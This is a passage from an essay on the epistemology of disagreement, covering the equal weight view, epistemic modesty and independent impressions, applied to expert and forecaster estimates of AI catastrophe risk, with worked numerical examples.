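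The Total Evidence View is hard to apply because the person who has read the evidence correctly should revise their estimate less, and both people think they have read it correctly. One forecaster at 40% and another at 0.1% could each cite Kelly as a reason not to change their estimate. The view does give them a reason to recheck the arguments instead of just counting how many people hold each opinion. Rechecking works better for a proof, which others can check line by line, than for an argument about AI catastrophe, where many steps are matters of judgement.

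### Applying the equal weight view to itself

Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself disputed. A philosopher who accepts it will meet equally able philosophers who reject it, and should then become less confident in it.

Elga (2010) argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that views like his can give incoherent advice when philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement. A philosopher who holds the equal weight view has to follow it and also move towards a rival view that recommends standing firm. Elga's solution is to give ground on many subjects but not on this one, an exception that looks convenient. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen says he has become less confident in conciliation because good philosophers reject it, but suspects he is still "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

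The objection does little to help an outlier on AI risk. Suppose Maya says 40% and her only peer says 10%. The equal weight view would move her to 25%, and standing firm would leave her at 40%. If she can't decide between the two rules and averages their results, she still moves to 32.5%.

### The premises applied to AI risk

Whether the first premise is true depends on the group. Evan Hubinger's forecast is far above the LEAP experts' median but could be below that of the safety leaders at the 2026 summit, so he might have to lower his forecast to move toward the first group and raise it to move toward the second.

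Elga's example for the second premise fits AI risk well. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even before considering abortion, Ann expects Beth to be less likely than she is to get it right. Beth may be clever and well informed, but Ann doesn't regard her as a peer on this question, so the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to move halfway toward Beth's opinion.

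People who disagree about AI catastrophe also tend to disagree about many related issues. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, for example, the concerned participants and the sceptics differed about timelines, economic growth and theoretical arguments. A participant on either side who thinks the other side is wrong about all of these has a reason not to treat them as peers on catastrophe.

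Elga argues that if Ann set aside her views on all the connected issues, she would have no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability. This is a reply to the objection that Ann should treat those issues as one large question and stop marking Beth down for disagreeing about them. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they also disagree about whether this makes Beth a good judge of ethics. Similarly, superforecasters can point to their record on elections and safety researchers to their knowledge of AI, but the two groups disagree about which better prepares someone to judge catastrophe.

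Elga doesn't think this lets people ignore everyone outside their own camp. He says his view requires much more deference than most people show, especially between people who agree on most of the surrounding issues. Two safety researchers who share timelines but put the risk at 5% and 60% have less excuse for keeping their estimates unchanged than a safety researcher and an economist do. The XPT's two groups also had similar overall accuracy, which gives each a weak reason, independent of the dispute, to take the other seriously.

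The third premise, about independence, often fails. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it, and who couldn't believe this was an accident. Students who adopt a teacher's view add no evidence for it, like the followers in Goldman's argument. Both AI researchers and safety researchers may have picked up their views on catastrophe from their mentors.

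Shared errors can greatly change how far an outlier should move. In the earlier example, the opinions of 1,000 people were worth only about 3.3 independent ones. If Maya is as reliable as any one of them and her errors are unrelated to theirs, her forecast deserves about 23% of the weight, and the weighted arithmetic mean moves her from 40% to about 13%. If all 1,000 were independent, she would have to move almost all the way to their 5%. But if Maya took her 40% from friends who all read the same few authors, the friends' agreement adds little support for it.

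The fourth premise requires a reason that doesn't depend on the dispute, because otherwise anyone could dismiss any critic. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, defends the principle that people should judge the other side's reliability independently of their own reasoning on the disputed question. The philosopher Richard Foley, whom Christensen discusses, takes the opposite view, that disagreement can itself be a reason to dismiss someone, since a person who reaches what looks like the wrong answer seems unreliable.

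By that principle, Maya can't discount the group on the grounds that it underestimates the danger. She could fairly give her own view more weight because she has spent a year on a question that the others answered in a few minutes. But that reason isn't decisive, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also studied the subject at length and remained sceptical. Evidence that the others lacked would be a better reason.

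### Private evidence and double counting

Suppose a group puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, and one member has evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49, and multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 49, or about 17%.

If nobody else in the group has this evidence, and the member otherwise agrees with the group, the member should say 17%. This would make the member an outlier, but going back to 2% would mean ignoring important evidence that only they have. Elga gives the example of a person who has secretly seeded the clouds to make it rain. That person should adopt the probability a weather forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her actual forecast of 5%.

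If the group has already used the evidence, its 2% estimate reflects that evidence, and without it the group would have said about 0.2%. A member who starts from 2% and multiplies the odds by ten has counted the evidence twice, and their estimate should still be 2%.

An outsider can't tell these two members apart by their forecasts, since both say 17% and both sincerely believe they have strong evidence. The difference may become clear if they share that evidence.

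| The group's response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It moves to about 17% | The evidence was new, and the group agrees about its strength |
| It stays at 2% and can show how it had already used the evidence | The member counted the evidence twice |
| It moves to about 4% | The evidence was new, but the group thinks it is much weaker |
| It stays at 2%, although the evidence was new | The group thinks the evidence is irrelevant, or hasn't taken it seriously |

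In the third case, they need to share their reasons too. Suppose the member heard about an alarming test result at work, and thinks there was an 80% chance of hearing such a result if a catastrophe is coming and an 8% chance if it isn't. Colleagues point out that alarming results spread quickly through a company, and put the second figure at 40%. The evidence is then only twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, which raises a 2% probability of catastrophe to about 4%. If the member still puts the second figure at 8%, the two sides have the same evidence and disagree about how to read it, as in Kelly's examples.

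An employee of an AI company who can't share confidential evidence could ask outsiders what probability they would give if an unreleased model had a certain ability. If the employee trusts the outsiders' judgement, then by Elga's reasoning they should adopt the answer as their own estimate. But the question might reveal the secret. Other people may also have private evidence, and equally strong reassuring evidence would bring the combined estimate back to 2%.

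### Epistemic modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) applies the equal weight view to everyday life. Lewis argues that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any one equally reliable person, and should nearly always adopt the view that an idealised consensus of experts would support.

In Lewis's main example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have told each other all their reasons. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because favouring either of them would lead to larger errors on average. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since they have no more reason than the outsider to favour either of them. Adam can't justify a higher number by citing the shape of the leaves, because his 80% already takes it into account.

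People often reject expert opinion on the grounds that the experts are biased. Lewis replies that anyone who does this also has to show that they are less biased than the experts, or better judges in some other way. He accepts that the best contrarians are right more often than chance would predict, but in his experience, most of their bold claims are still wrong.

Lewis's advice is hardest to follow when it isn't clear who the experts are. He gives the example of the early 1940s, when experts on explosives would probably have said that nobody was about to build a vastly more powerful bomb, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. An outsider had to see that the question was about physics to know whom to trust. With AI catastrophe, no group is expert on every step, so choosing the experts already requires some judgement about the risk.

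Lewis suggests checking whether one group persuades the other when they talk, but neither group persuaded the other in the XPT. When experts disagree and nobody can tell which to trust, he recommends having little confidence in any answer. That counts against a forecast of 0.01% as well as one of 90%, since both require high confidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) asks when people should expect to do something unusually well, and argues against modesty as a general rule. Yudkowsky has a stake in the answer, since he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is well known for warning that AI will probably kill everyone.

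Yudkowsky objects that modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. He thinks someone who has studied probability and practised correcting common biases should ask how accurate people with that training are. Under modesty, as he describes it, they can consider only the accuracy of people who believe they reason well, a group that includes every crank. He also asked a defender of modesty why they didn't believe in God when most people do. The defender replied "just no", which Yudkowsky takes as an admission that everyone relies on their own judgement somewhere.

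The example of God is a good objection to majority rule but a weaker one to Lewis's approach. He discounts the number of believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and he gives more weight to better-informed groups. He arrives at a probability of about 10% that God exists, but he had to use his own judgement to choose the weights.

Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. He wanted to write a careful script, while she wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. After that, he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard him out.

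A crank could use Yudkowsky's argument too. He answers that no rule of reasoning can prevent people from misusing it. That is true, but a sincere outlier still needs some way to find out whether they are the crank. Training is a good reason for confidence only if it makes people more accurate, and the best way to check that is to score their forecasts. Lewis could agree, because he gives more weight to people who are demonstrably better judges. Nobody has a record that demonstrates better judgment about AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that an outlier can be right to keep their view, but it doesn't show that he or any other particular outlier on AI risk is right to do so.

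### What to believe and what to report

*Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an independent impression as what a person would believe if they ignored whether others agree with them. It can include reasons they learned from other people. An all-things-considered belief also takes into account what others think and how reliable they seem. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias, who complained that there was no accepted term for people's opinions before they factored in everyone else's.

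Maya's independent impression could be 40% and her all-things-considered belief 13%. She should use the 13% to decide how much to donate to AI safety or whether to change careers, because it takes more information into account. But the 40% is more useful to survey organisers who want to learn what each person's own reading of the evidence adds.

A reader of Lewis's essay describes a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each guess is a weighted average of the person's own observation and the average of all earlier guesses. The more people deferred to earlier guesses, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the true weight, because the first few people had too much influence. If everyone after the first person bases 90% of their guess on the earlier average, the first person's observation accounts for about 66% of the average of 100 guesses, compared with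 1% without deference.

Repeated surveys of AI risk could have the same problem. Suppose five researchers know that the last survey's median was 5%, and each moves their answer nine tenths of the way from their own impression to that figure. A year later, new evidence has made all five more worried, but they still defer to the same figure.

| | Independent impressions | Median | Answers after deferring | Median |
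|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 40% | 5% | 4.6%, 4.7%, 5%, 6.5%, 8.5% | 5% |
| Second year | 10%, 20%, 20%, 40%, 60% | 20% | 5.5%, 6.5%, 6.5%, 8.5%, 10.5% | 6.5% |

In the first year, the researchers would appear from the survey to nearly agree, even though their impressions range from 1% to 40%. In the second, the median impression is four times as high, but the survey's median has barely changed. If all five had deferred completely, the survey result would have been 5% both times. Anyone who treated the answers as five separate opinions would also count the earlier survey five times.

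People can defer to experts and still feel that their original reasoning was right. *Six Roles for Inclination* calls this feeling an inclination and argues that it can help groups of inquirers become more accurate. Someone might therefore reasonably spend years developing an argument they think is probably wrong. If nobody did, a group would be less likely to discover that its consensus was mistaken.

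Existing studies collect a mixture of impressions and all-things-considered beliefs. The XPT's first-stage forecasts, which people made alone, are probably closer to independent impressions than its final ones. LEAP pays for accuracy on some questions, which gives its panellists a reason to take other people's views into account. A survey could ask people for their impression first and then for their all-things-considered belief, and the difference would show how far each person had deferred. The answers would be imperfect, because people can't always tell whether an opinion they picked up long ago is their own impression or someone else's.
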